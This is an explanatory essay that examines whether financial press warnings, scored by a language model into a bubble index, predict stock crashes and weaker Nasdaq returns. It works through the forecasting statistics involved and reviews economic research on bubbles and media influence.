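*Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) found signs of availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Investors gave higher crash probabilities after bad market events that the financial press had made prominent, and also after earthquakes, which usually have very little to do with share prices. An early version of the abstract also linked recent market declines to higher estimates. The survey answers were consistent with investors' behavior, since less money tended to flow into mutual funds when crash estimates were high.

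In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024), the same economists separated each estimate into a part that economic fundamentals could explain and a subjective remainder, then used a language model to measure the emotion in what respondents wrote. The subjective part was strongly associated with negative feelings. The study covers investors, but journalists live through the same market falls and interview the same frightened people, so they presumably share some of the bias.

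Editors may also have professional reasons to warn. Readers remember a magazine that recommended shares just before a crash, but soon forget a warning that came to nothing. Suppose an editor considers a missed crash nine times as bad as a false alarm. Warning then makes sense whenever the chance of a crash is above 10 percent, the point at which the expected harm from staying silent (0.1 × 9) equals the expected harm from warning (0.9 × 1). Most of the warnings would turn out to be false alarms even if the editor judged the risk perfectly. A language model given only the published warning, without the editor's 10 percent threshold, could easily estimate the chance of a crash at 40 percent.

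The press also has a reason to warn of too many crashes because alarming stories attract readers. This reason is probably weaker for a magazine with many long-standing subscribers, who would notice if it predicted a crash every year.

The size of the discount depends on why the press warns too often. Editors' incentives change little from month to month, so they would inflate warnings by roughly the same amount all the time. Fear left over from recent losses would inflate warnings most just after prices have dropped and least near the top of a long boom. If fear is the cause, a strong warning in the middle of a boom would deserve a smaller discount than an equally strong one just after a crash, and dividing the odds by 4.1 in both cases would get at least one of them wrong.

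### Reasonable warnings and early ones

A warning can be reasonable even if no crash follows. Guo reports that in roughly half of the American episodes that looked like bubbles, prices kept rising, as they did for aircraft shares in the 1950s, entertainment shares in the 1960s and health care shares in the late 1970s. A journalist who warned about every such episode would have been wrong about half the time, but an even chance of a collapse justifies a warning, and so does a much smaller chance if readers could lose a third of their savings.

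This justifies individual warnings and the decision to print them, but not the average. The same rough count that gives 19 major crashes in 170 years would give about 68 if the chance of a crash had been 20 percent. An editor can justify printing a warning about a 5.7 percent risk without exaggerating it to 20 percent.

Some people go further and say that talking about a bubble prevents one, so a warning that wasn't followed by a crash might have worked. *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, published by the asset management firm Acadian, rejects this. People discussed the Mississippi and South Sea bubbles endlessly at the time, in letters, poems and songs, and prices collapsed anyway. These cases show that talk is not enough to stop a bubble, but they don't rule out that it sometimes helps, because a bubble that never grew would not be recorded as one.

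The best defence of the press may be that its warnings are early. Acadian lists *New York Times* headlines from 1929, including a report on 30 April of a speaker who called the "speculative mania" a peril to the nation. With a six-month limit, that warning counts as correct by two days, because the crash came on 28 October. The debate had already begun by 17 February, when the paper reported a broker's defence of stock speculation against the charge of gambling. A warning printed that day would count as a false alarm, even though an investor who acted on it would have escaped the crash. However, Acadian chose a year known to have ended badly, and a similar list from a harmless year might look just as ominous.

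The press's warnings would look much more accurate if they were judged over two years instead of six months. With one major crash every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within two years is about 20 percent, the same as the average probability that the coverage implied for six months. If the writers meant "in the next couple of years" and the language model interpreted that as "in the next six months", their warnings may have been close to calibrated. The economists could check by having the model estimate a two-year probability from the same articles. If the estimate were still 20 percent, the mistake would be mostly about timing, but if it rose to 50 percent, the press would be overstating the danger over two years as well.

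## Testing whether intense warnings predict weaker returns

Crashes are rare, with perhaps twenty in 170 years. Returns are easier to study because every month has a return over the following year, and nobody has to decide how big a fall counts as a crash. As mentioned earlier, high index readings preceded weaker Nasdaq returns over 12 to 24 months, and 中财网 adds that the index reduced the error in 12-month forecasts by 11 percent. News coverage of the study gives no slopes, standard errors or test dates, so readers have to work out how large an effect the 11 percent implies and how easily chance could have produced it.

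### The forecasting equation

Economists usually test a predictor of returns with a linear regression:

r(t, t + h) = α + β · x(t) + ε(t, t + h)

Here r(t, t + h) is the return over the h months after month t, and x(t) is the index reading in month t. The constant α is the expected return when x is zero. The slope β is how much the expected return changes when x rises by one unit, and the error ε is the part of the return that the index doesn't predict. It helps to measure x in standard deviations from its average, so that zero is an ordinary month and 1 is a month with fairly intense warnings. If intense warnings precede weak returns, β is negative.

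Suppose h is 12 months, α is 12 percent and β is −8 points. The expected return is then 12 percent after an ordinary month, 4 percent after a reading of 1 and −4 percent after a reading of 2.

A straight line may fit poorly, though, because it assumes that a move from calm to ordinary coverage matters as much as a move from ordinary to alarmed coverage. If only the most intense warnings predict returns, the line will understate their effect and overstate the effect of mild ones. A simple check is to sort the months into five groups by index reading and compare the average returns that followed each group.

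### What an 11 percent smaller error means

A regression fitted to a whole record always fits it at least as well as a plain average does, even if the predictor is a column of random numbers. Economists therefore prefer an out-of-sample test. To forecast the return for 1990, they estimate α and β using data up to the end of 1989 and then put in the latest index reading. They also make a rival forecast, which is just the average of all returns up to that date. They repeat this for every later year and compare the errors:

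R² (out of sample) = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of the historical average)

A positive result means that the model beat the historical average, and a negative one means that investors would have done better to ignore the model. In the invented example below, the historical average stays at 10 percent for simplicity.

| Year | Actual return | Forecast from the index | Squared error of the index | Squared error of the average |
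|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 324 | 400 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 49 | 25 |
| 3 | −20 | 8 | 784 | 900 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 49 | 25 |
| Mean | | | 301.5 | 337.5 |

The out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − 301.5 / 337.5, or about 11 percent. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, fell only 5 or 6 percent, from 18.4 points to 17.4. The forecast based on the index was the worse one in two of the four years. For the bad year, it was a gain of 8 percent, but investors lost 20 percent.

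中财网 says that "error" shrank by 11 percent, but not which kind of error. It probably means squared error, because economists normally report R-squared for this kind of test, and a journalist could easily turn "an R-squared of 11 percent" into "11 percent less error". If the typical error itself fell by 11 percent, R-squared would be 1 − 0.89², or 21 percent, which would be extraordinary for yearly stock returns. It's also unclear what the economists measured the improvement against. They may have used the historical average, or a model that already contained other predictors, which would be a harder test. They may even have fitted the regression to the full sample.

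If the 11 percent does refer to squared error, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error falls only from 25 points to 25 × √0.89, or 23.6. (The Nasdaq's yearly price changes between 1972 and 2013 had a standard deviation of about 27.) The same R-squared implies that the expected return falls by about √0.11 × 25, or 8.3 points, for each standard deviation that the index rises, which would wipe out most of a normal year's gain. The error falls so little because stock returns vary so much that even a large change in the expected return explains little of what happens in any single year.

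With an average return of 12 percent and errors that follow a bell curve, the odds would change like this:

| Index reading | Expected return | Chance of a loss | Chance of losing more than 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 percent | 31 percent | 9 percent |
| One standard deviation above | 4 percent | 44 percent | 16 percent |
| Two standard deviations above | −5 percent | 58 percent | 26 percent |

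Even after a very strong warning, investors would make money in about four years out of ten.

### Forty-two years of returns

The Nasdaq began in 1971 and the archive ends in 2013, so there are 42 full calendar years in which to test the relationship. The usual measure of whether chance could explain a slope is its t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error. If the index had no predictive power, a value beyond 2 in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty. For a regression with one predictor and n separate observations,

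t = √( R² · (n − 2) / (1 − R²) )

With an ordinary R-squared of 0.11 and 42 years of data, the t-statistic is 2.2, which narrowly passes the usual significance test. The standard error of the slope is then about 3.7 points, so the true effect of a one-standard-deviation rise could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

However, researchers usually calculate a 12-month return every month instead of once a year, which would turn 42 years into 504 observations. The return from January to December shares eleven months with the return from February to the next January, so a single bad month appears in twelve observations. The extra observations therefore add very little information, and the t-statistic of 7.9 that the formula gives for 504 observations overstates the evidence. Economists have standard corrections for this overlap, but these tend to correct too little when the windows are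 long compared with the sample. If the study reports a t-statistic of 5 or 6 for the Nasdaq, the overlap is the first thing to check.

A longer horizon weakens the test further because only 21 separate two-year periods fit into 42 years. An R-squared of 0.11 across those periods gives a t-statistic of 1.5.

Finding the pattern at both 12 and 24 months also adds little evidence. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008), Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw calculated that when a predictor as persistent as the dividend yield has no real power, its estimated slopes at one and two years have a correlation of 99 percent, so a chance pattern at one horizon will almost certainly appear at the other.

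Standard errors can also be too small because returns vary more at some times than at others. Bigger swings tend to follow booms, so if the index is high during booms, the readings that most affect the slope come just before the most volatile years. The simple formula doesn't account for this, so the 2.2 probably overstates the strength of the evidence a little.

### An index that rises with prices

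Journalists write about speculation and euphoria while people are making money, so a bubble index probably rises when share prices do. It also changes slowly. In *Predictive Regressions* (1999), Robert Stambaugh showed that these two properties together bias the estimated slope in short samples.

The bias arises even if returns are random. Suppose the index rises whenever the market has a run of good returns. Its highest reading then comes at the end of the longest run, and the returns that followed must have been worse, or the index would have risen further. A researcher looking back over the full record therefore sees a high reading followed by weak returns. Investors couldn't have used this pattern at the time because they didn't know that the reading was the peak.

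For a monthly regression the bias is roughly

bias in β ≈ −(σᵤᵥ / σᵥ²) · (1 + 3φ) / n

where σᵤᵥ is the covariance between surprises in returns and surprises in the index, σᵥ² is the variance of the index surprises, φ is the share of the index's level that carries over from one month to the next, and n is the number of months. If prices and the index tend to jump together, σᵤᵥ is positive and the bias makes the slope look more negative than it is. That would exaggerate exactly the effect the study found.

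The size of the bias depends on how closely the two surprises move together. With φ at 0.98 and 504 months of data, a correlation of 0.3 makes the 12-month slope about 0.9 points too negative, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it about 2.4 points too negative. Correcting for this reduces the slope's magnitude from 8.3 points to 7.4 or 5.9, and the t-statistic from 2.2 to 2.0 or 1.6. The bias alone is unlikely to have created the whole result, but correcting for it leaves the result's statistical significance marginal.

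The bias could also run in the other direction. If journalists, like investors, become more alarmed when prices fall, the surprises would be negatively correlated and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. An index that mixes euphoria with worry could be biased in either direction. The economists can measure the correlation directly, since they have both series.

### How much depends on the dot-com years

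Between 1972 and 2013 the Nasdaq rose by an average of 12 percent a year, but it rose by 86 percent in 1999 and fell by 39, 21 and 32 percent in the next three years. A few readings around that time could produce the whole result.

To see how, imagine an index that takes one high value in a handful of Januaries and one low value in all the others. The table shows how well it would appear to predict the Nasdaq's price change over each calendar year from 1972 to 2013 in an ordinary regression fitted to all 42 years.

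| Januaries with a high reading | Average change over the year that followed | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 only | −39 percent | 9 percent |
| 2000 to 2002 | −31 percent | 20 percent |
| 1999 to 2002 | −2 percent | 3 percent |
| 1998 to 2002 | 7 percent | 1 percent |

An index that was high only in January 2000 would nearly match the reported 11 percent without containing any information about the other 41 years. But if the warning starts two years earlier, almost all of the apparent skill disappears, because anyone who sold in January 1998 missed gains of 40 and 86 percent. *The Economist* published its editorial on "America's bubble economy" in April 1998. The study's return result therefore depends heavily on whether coverage was much more intense at the start of 2000 than in 1998, not only on whether the magazine recognised the bubble.

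In the economists' main model, the probability of a bubble was 92 percent at the peak in 2000. That fits the better rows of the table, but the bottom row is still possible because the probability may have been nearly as high two years earlier.

Without 1998 to 2002, 37 years remain, and R-squared would still have to be about 10 percent for a t-statistic of 2. The year most likely to produce that is 2008, when the Nasdaq fell by 41 percent. A single high reading in January 2008 would yield an R-squared of about 10 percent across all 42 years, like the one in January 2000. If the warning index was also high in January 2006 and January 2007, when people were discussing the housing bubble but technology shares were still rising, R-squared drops to 4 percent. The other possibility is the slump of 1973 and 1974, when the Nasdaq lost more than half its value. Its main causes included an oil shock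 and inflation, so if bubble warnings predicted it, the report would need to explain why.

The most informative addition to the 11 percent would be a regression that leaves out the dot-com years. If the slope stayed near −8 points, the case for the index would be much stronger, even with a larger standard error. If it shrank to −1 or −2, the original result would reflect little more than *The Economist*'s worries in early 2000.

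### One result among many possible ones

The study's three models give widely different results for September 2026, and their results for returns could easily differ too. A researcher could also choose among several horizons and stock markets. Three models, three horizons and three markets make 27 regressions. If these were independent and the index were useless, there would still be a 75 percent chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5 percent level. The regressions overlap a great deal, so the real chance is lower, though still well above 5 percent. Even allowing only for the choice of model, a cautious researcher would require a t-statistic of about 2.5 instead of 2.

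The archive is British and the bubbles come from ten countries, so London share prices would be the obvious place to start, but the test uses the Nasdaq. The Nasdaq makes sense because people who ask about an AI bubble mostly own technology shares. But it also had the most famous technology boom and bust in history, so anyone who chose it with that in mind would expect the test to show that intense warnings predict weaker returns.

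One solution is to test the bubble index on older data. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler repeated an existing analysis of industry booms on American share prices from 1871 to 1938, which the original researchers had not used. They got the same results, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?* The bubble index's archive covers a longer period. If the index explained 11 percent of yearly London returns over 170 years, the t-statistic would be 4.6, and no single episode could account for the result.

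Other counts of bubble talk give the new study's finding some support. The stock-bubble theme in the *Wall Street Journal*, mentioned earlier, also predicted weaker markets. *Bubble talk is bubbling up*, a post from SentimenTrader, a firm that sells market signals, reports that the S&P 500 returned an annualised 3.0 percent when "bubble" articles made up more than 0.45 percent of the total over four weeks, and 27.1 percent when there were relatively few. The direction matches the new study, but the gap is too large to take literally. American shares have returned about 10 percent a year over the long run, so 27.1 percent suggests a short or unusually strong period. The 0.45 percent threshold is also so specific that somebody may well have chosen it after looking at the returns.

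### The record of earlier predictors

Economists have proposed dozens of variables that seem to predict the stock market, and most of them have a poor record. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal examined the best-known ones, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the amount of new shares companies issued, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008). The equity premium is the return on shares minus the return on safe short-term debt. For each variable, they asked how an investor would have done by re-estimating the regression every period with only the data then available.

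Welch and Goyal found that most of the models predicted returns less accurately than the historical average. The models had predicted badly for about thirty years by then, and in many cases their earlier success came largely from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. To show this, Welch and Goyal plotted the running total of the average's squared errors minus each model's. The line climbs fairly steadily for a reliable predictor, but for many of the models it jumped during the oil shock and then drifted down for decades. The same plot would be easy to make for the bubble index and would show whether its apparent predictive power comes entirely from 2000.

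A predictor with some real power can still fail this way, because estimating its slope adds noise to every forecast. With n years of past data and a well-behaved predictor, the model is expected to beat the average only if the true R-squared exceeds roughly 1 / (n + 2), which is about 4.5 percent after 20 years. If the bubble index truly explained 11 percent of the variation in yearly returns, an investor with 20 years of data would on average see an out-of-sample R-squared of about 7 percent. An out-of-sample result of 11 percent therefore means that the true relationship is stronger than that or that the test period was lucky.

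John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008) that no sensible investor would use a regression as mechanically as Welch and Goyal assumed. If a high dividend yield should in theory raise expected returns, but the estimate for some decade has the opposite sign, an investor would attribute the estimate to noise and use the historical average instead. Campbell and Thompson added that rule and another that replaces any negative forecast of the equity premium with zero. With these restrictions, many of the predictors beat the historical average. The gains were small, but Campbell and Thompson showed that even a small R-squared can be valuable to an investor who adjusts a portfolio in response to the forecasts.

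The rule about signs could matter a great deal for the bubble index. A regression run in January 2000 would have included the previous two years, when intense warnings preceded enormous gains. Suppose it therefore gave a slope of +5 percentage points per standard deviation, and the index was two standard deviations above average. The regression would have forecast a gain of 22 percent for 2000. The actual change was −39 percent, so the squared error would have been about 3,700. An investor who rejected the positive slope and used the average of 12 percent would have had a squared error of about 2,600, which is still large but about 30 percent smaller.

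Investors probably would not have insisted on a negative slope at that point. The theory behind dividend yields is old and fairly clear, but in 1999 many people believed that excitement about internet shares would draw in more buyers and push prices higher, and for two years they had been right. Choosing the sign in 2026 therefore brings hindsight into the test. The other restriction would stop the index from ever forecasting that shares will do worse than cash, even though a very strong warning might mean that.

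In 2024, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, by Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov, updated the exercise with data through 2021. It re-examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after the original study. More than a third of these variables no longer worked even when fitted to the whole sample. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample, which leaves at most about ten of the 29.

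On this basis, a reader might give any new predictor a one-in-three chance of holding up before looking at the details. The bubble index has a plausible story and a very long archive in its favour, but there have been few bubbles to test it on. The language model's training data may also include how each one ended, in which case no test on old data is fully out of sample.

### Whether the index adds anything to prices

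Investors can tell that shares are expensive without a language model, by dividing a company's share price by its average profits over ten years or by checking how far the market has risen since last year. Journalists look at the same figures before they write about bubbles, so any ability the index has to predict returns could come entirely from information already in those figures.

The way to find out is to put all of them in the same regression:

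r(t, t + 12) = α + β · x(t) + γ · v(t) + δ · m(t) + ε(t, t + 12)

where v is a valuation ratio and m is the market's return over the past year or two. If β stays clearly negative, the coverage contains something that the prices don't. If it shrinks to nothing, an investor can skip the magazine and use the ratio.

With so few years, though, the test may not give a clear answer. Suppose, leaving out past returns, that the index and the valuation ratio would each explain 11 percent of the variation in yearly returns alone, and that their correlation is 0.7. Together they would explain about 13 percent. Adding the valuation ratio would reduce the index's slope from 8.3 points to 4.9 and its t-statistic over 42 years from 2.2 to 0.9. The index would still make a real contribution, but it would take about 180 years of returns for its t-statistic to reach 2. A weak result on the Nasdaq would therefore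 not prove that the coverage is redundant.

*The Economist* has made a related comparison using internet searches instead of its own archive. In a passage quoted by the investment blog Capital Spectator (2025), the magazine argues that surges in Google searches forecast an imminent fall much better than valuations do. Its examples include bitcoin, the video-game retailer GameStop, the ARKK fund of fast-growing technology companies, and SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money to buy a private business. The price of each dropped considerably in the 12 months after searches peaked.

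This evidence is weaker than it sounds. All four cases are well known because they boomed and collapsed, so the comparison leaves out investments that people searched for eagerly and that then kept rising. Nobody can identify a peak in searches until searches have fallen. The magazine also notes that prices in these four cases "spiked at almost exactly the same time as Googling did", so using the peak in searches is almost the same as using the peak in the price, which is what a forecast is meant to identify.

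A better test would compare months when the intensity of the warnings didn't match valuations. Shares are sometimes expensive while journalists are calm, perhaps because interest rates are low and high prices seem justified. At other times journalists describe a mania in one industry while the market as a whole looks reasonably priced. If returns were weak after intense warnings at ordinary valuations, and normal after calm coverage at high valuations, the articles would help predict returns beyond what valuations alone can predict. The study's archive of 170 years and ten countries probably contains enough of both kinds of month for this test, but the Nasdaq's 42 years almost certainly don't.

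## Why intense warnings might precede weak returns, and contrary evidence

There are four plausible explanations for why intense bubble warnings might precede weak returns. One is that traders are slow to correct real mistakes in prices, so an alert reader can profit from the warnings until enough other people do the same. Another is that journalists write about bubbles only when shares are expensive, in which case a price ratio could replace the warnings. Each of the four explanations also implies something else that researchers can check.

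| Explanation | How it would work | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Slow correction | Journalists notice real overpricing, and traders who also see it have reasons not to sell yet | Prices often rise further before they fall, and warnings predict returns even among equally expensive markets |
| High valuations | Journalists write about bubbles when shares are expensive, and expensive shares tend to earn less | Warnings add nothing to a valuation ratio |
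| Influence | Alarming articles persuade readers to sell | Prices fall soon after publication, even when the articles contain no new facts |
| Chance | A few episodes happened to fit | The link disappears in new data, such as the years since 2013 |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Because there are so few independent years of Nasdaq returns, chance can't be ruled out until there are new data. Other research can help assess the remaining three, although some of it seems to contradict the new study.

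### Why traders might keep shares they know are overpriced

Fama's objection to bubbles is that people would sell shares that were clearly too expensive. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier answered it in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) with a model in which professional traders know that shares are overpriced and still have good reason to hold them. It works in four steps:

1. Good news, such as a new technology, makes a share's justified price grow unusually fast. At some unannounced date the good news runs out and the justified price slows down, but enthusiastic buyers keep pushing the market price up at the old rate.
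2. Professional traders notice the gap one after another. A trader who notices it can't tell how many others already have.
3. No single trader can bring the price down. It collapses only when a certain share of them have sold.
4. Each trader wants to sell just before that happens, because the price is still rising quickly.

Waiting another month earns the extra growth, g − r, where g is the growth rate of the market price and r is the normal rate. But there is a chance h that the collapse comes during that month and wipes out a share β of the price. A trader therefore sells when

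h · β = g − r

Suppose the price outpaces its justified value by 2 percent a month, traders notice the overpricing at an even pace over four years, and the price collapses once half of them have sold. Half have noticed after 24 months. Since the price has not yet collapsed, a trader deciding whether to sell can rule out the earliest dates when the overpricing could have begun, which leaves about 24 equally likely starting months. The chance of a collapse in the next month is therefore about 1 in 24, or 4.2 percent, and holding is profitable until the possible loss reaches 48 percent. The gap takes 33 months to grow that large, so the bubble lasts nine months after half the traders have noticed it, and then the price falls by nearly half.

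If a journalist warned about this market after 12 months, its shares would beat a normal return by 27 percent over the next year but trail it by 21 percent over two years. If slow correction explains the Nasdaq result, the effect should usually be clearer over 24 months than over 12, unless journalists notice bubbles late.

Some evidence suggests that professionals behave this way. In *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, Powell describes research by Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors. These funds held unusually large amounts of technology shares during the dot-com boom, and their holdings peaked about six months before the crash. Powell also recounts how Julian Robertson, who ran the hedge fund firm Tiger Management, refused to join in. Clients withdrew billions, and Robertson closed the fund in March 2000, the month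 the Nasdaq peaked. Impatient clients are another reason not to sell early, one the model leaves out.

Overpricing can also last because investors disagree about what shares are worth. *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) reviews theories of this kind. If pessimists can't easily bet against a share, optimists set its price. A magazine that prints the pessimists' case would then report an opinion that the price doesn't reflect.

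### Expensive shares without a mistake

High valuations could produce the same pattern without any bubble. Suppose a share pays 5 a year forever. Investors who want a 5 percent return will pay 100 for it, and those who accept 4 percent will pay 125. If a journalist warned that 125 was too high, lower returns would follow even though investors had not mispriced the share.

However, this can't explain expected losses, because an investor content with a low return can keep the money in cash. If the 11 percent figure from the previous section refers to squared error, it implies an expected loss of about 5 percent after a very strong warning. If that estimate is roughly right, at least some buyers must have been too optimistic.

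It is hard to tell whether journalists' warnings contain any information that valuation ratios don't. Thesmar and Verner, in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, collected the return forecasts of an independent share analysis firm from 1956 to 2024. The firm expected higher returns when shares were cheap relative to profits and lower returns after prices had risen, and its forecasts helped predict returns. The expectations of individual investors and other professional forecasters had little relation to the firm's, or tended to move in the opposite direction. So an outside observer can apparently judge the market better than most of the people in it. But the firm's forecasts followed the ratio of profits to prices so closely that much of its skill may have come from relying on that ratio, and the same may be true of good financial journalists.

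In *Bubbles Talk*, Chen and colleagues compared forecasts based on common financial and economic indicators with forecasts that also used features of the news, such as its tone and how much articles focused on the same topics. The forecasts with news were more accurate out of sample, which counts against the idea that articles only repeat price data. However, the researchers were mainly predicting measures of how bubbly prices were, and an index can predict those measures well without predicting returns.

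### Can articles push prices down?

The best-known evidence that a newspaper can move the market is Paul Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007). Tetlock used a computer to count words from 77 categories of a psychological dictionary in the *Wall Street Journal*'s daily market column, "Abreast of the Market", from 1984 to 1999, and combined the counts into one measure of pessimism. When the column was one standard deviation more pessimistic than usual, the Dow Jones index of large American companies tended to return about 0.08 percentage points less the next day. Most of that effect reversed within the week.

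Tetlock interpreted the rebound as a sign that the column had affected investors' mood. If it had contained real news about companies, prices would have stayed down. The rebound also makes this effect on mood a poor explanation for weak returns over the following year. In a monthly study, the forward return starts at the end of the month. Much of the fall would happen before then and some of the recovery afterwards, so intense warnings would precede slightly better returns.

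Warnings could still work slowly, by persuading a few more readers each month. The Railway Mania of the 1840s is a good test of the press's influence, because contemporaries blamed *The Times* and *The Economist* for ending it. An index of British railway shares doubled between the middle of 1843 and the summer of 1845, fell sharply that autumn and ended the decade well below where it had started. In *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012) compared weekly prices for 591 railway shares with what the papers had printed.

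The trade press had good reason to encourage the boom, since advertisements, mostly from companies seeking investors for new lines, made up 55 percent of the words in the *Railway Times* in 1845. The researchers measured the tone of its articles with software that counted positive words. They also read four years of articles themselves and scored reports of past events separately from forecasts. They then tested whether tone in one week helped predict railway returns over the next four weeks. Rising share prices made later editorials more cheerful, and there were signs that reports of past events affected prices. But optimistic forecasts had no such effect, so the researchers concluded that the press had not inflated the bubble.

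*The Times* ran editorials about railways in 39 different weeks between 1843 and 1850, and *The Economist* ran 16 on its front page. In the week after these critics published an editorial, railway shares rose by an average of 0.38 percent for each paper. Railway shares fell two weeks after the articles in *The Economist*, but the total change over four weeks was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

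*The Economist* published an especially strong attack on railway speculation on 5 April 1845. It argued that the new lines would drain the country's capital and that many shareholders would be unable to pay the instalments they still owed. Prices kept rising until the summer. Campbell and colleagues think the crash came when a poor harvest and a flood of competing schemes made investors doubt that dividends would last. Railway dividends later fell from 7 percent in 1847 to 3 percent in 1850. In this case, the magazine identified part of the problem months before the market reacted, as the slow correction explanation would predict.

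The railway study has two weaknesses as evidence against press influence. It looks only about a month ahead, so it would miss slow persuasion. It also averages over many editorials, and one of them could have mattered far more than the rest. The researchers doubt that the articles of October 1845 caused the crash, because those articles mostly repeated arguments from earlier in the year. But repeated arguments can be enough to trigger a crash in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, where traders who already know that shares are overpriced are waiting for one another to sell. A prominent public event can lead them to sell together even if it tells them nothing new.

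Some modern evidence also suggests that stories can start a sell-off. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Mechanics of How Social Media Turbocharges Asset Bubbles*, the researcher Ash fed Twitter posts about GameStop into a model of a bubble. The model matched the general timing of the peak and the crash, but not the size of the price swing. Contagious stories could therefore have driven GameStop's price, though a model that fits one famous episode is weak evidence that they did.

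The amount of press coverage might matter more than its tone. *Media Coverage and the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, by Lily Fang and Joel Peress, reports that American shares with heavy press coverage earned less than shares that the press ignored. One reason may be that few investors know about an obscure company, so its shares must offer a higher return to attract buyers. If the same applied to whole markets, weak returns would follow any surge in coverage, whether or not it contained warnings. Among the railway shares, however, Campbell and colleagues found no such difference in returns after allowing for company size and other risks.

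### When worried news precedes higher returns

Asaf Manela and Alan Moreira found the opposite relationship in *News Implied Volatility and Disaster Concerns* (2017). They started with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, calculated from the prices of options (contracts that investors often use as insurance). Because the VIX covers only recent decades, they used a statistical method to learn which words on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* tended to appear when the index was high, then applied it to front pages going back to 1890.

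Manela and Moreira's measure rose during wars, financial crises and stock market crashes. In American data since the Second World War, high readings preceded above-average returns, and most of the link came from news about wars and government policy. Manela and Moreira explain the link as payment for risk, since people who fear a disaster buy shares only at a price low enough to offer a good return if it doesn't happen. The fear had some basis, because over the longer record the measure also rose just before economic disasters.

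One kind of worry can precede high returns and another low ones. Suppose, for example, that a realistic estimate puts a share's value in a year at 110. Investors who want their normal return of 5 percent will pay 104.76. If they become frightened and demand 12 percent, the price drops to 98.21, and the next buyer can expect to earn 12 percent. If they are instead excited and believe the share will be worth 130, they pay 123.81 and lose 11 percent when it turns out to be worth 110.

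Talk of overpricing should predict weak returns only while many investors ignore it, because the price then doesn't reflect the warning. If buyers share the journalists' worry, the price has already fallen. Journalists might sound equally worried in both cases.

The two kinds of worry can appear in the same newspaper. The stock-bubble theme that preceded weaker markets in Mai and Pukthuanthong's research also came from the *Wall Street Journal*. In an index that mixed the two, their signals would partly cancel out. The new study's scores for speculation, valuation worries and euphoria mostly measure overpricing, but regulators issue warnings both when markets boom and when banks are failing. At the start of 2009, for example, the papers were full of stories about reckless lending and collapsing banks. If the language model scored those stories as bubble coverage, the index was high just before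 the Nasdaq rose by 44 percent.

### What happens after a steep rise

Most bubble warnings follow large price increases, so it helps to know what such increases predict on their own. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases since 1928. In 21 of them a crash followed, which they defined as a fall of at least 40 percent within two years.

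The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the gain, from 20 percent for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53 percent at 100 points and 80 percent at 150 points. Yet average returns over the two years after a doubling were close to those of the market. Some industries kept rising, and even those that crashed had first gained another 30 percent, on average, over about six months.

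If all 21 crashing industries had risen by 30 percent and then fallen by 40 percent, their investors would have lost 22 percent. For the average of all 40 industries to match an ordinary two-year return of 17 percent, the other 19 would have had to gain about 60 percent. An investor who sold every industry after a steep rise would have avoided many crashes without improving their average return.

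This result conflicts with the simplest version of the new study's finding. If *The Economist* became alarmed only when prices had risen a lot, its warnings ought to predict crashes but not weak average returns. To predict weak returns, the warnings would have to reflect something besides the size of the rise, and Greenwood and the other two economists found several possibilities. Returns were lower when the rise had accelerated, when prices had become more volatile, when companies had issued many new shares and when young companies had outperformed old ones. Journalists write about all of these during a boom, and a language model could easily score such articles high for speculation or euphoria.

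With only 40 cases, some of these signs could have worked by luck. The economists checked the signs on foreign industries from 1985 to 2014, where volatility and share issues again helped predict crashes. After they adjusted for testing many signs at once, at least five still predicted returns.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler's February 2026 paper examines the whole American market, using a monthly price index of 100 large companies from 1792 to 2024. In 394 months, the index had risen by at least 50 percent over the previous three years. It gained another 50 percent within five years after 144 of those months, and gave back the entire gain after only 50. In 65 months, the index had doubled over the previous three years. It doubled again after 7 of those and gave back the entire gain after 10, but these overlapping months may reflect just one or two historical events.

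Counting only full reversals leaves out smaller losses, such as a 20 percent loss for an investor who bought after a 50 percent rise. So these figures contradict the idea that a boom usually ends in disaster, but they provide little evidence about whether returns tend to be weak over the next two years.

Their results for industries are more relevant. In data since 1926, industries that had doubled within 12 months had returns well below normal over the next 12, but about average relative to the rest of the market. The likely reason is that many industries boomed together shortly before the whole market did badly. A press index that detects excitement across the market, as the new study's may do, could therefore predict weak market returns even if identifying the booming industry doesn't help. But the useful evidence comes from a few market-wide episodes, so the pattern could be due to chance.

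### Why coverage of single companies looks different

Greenwood has also studied what people say during booms, and the results seem to undermine press warnings altogether. In *Bubble Beliefs* (2025), Christian Stolborg and Greenwood examined 5,306 episodes between 1980 and 2023 in which an American company's shares boomed and then crashed. In each episode, the shares at least doubled in price within a year, were valued at more than five times the company's annual sales or its accounting value, and then lost at least half their price within two years.

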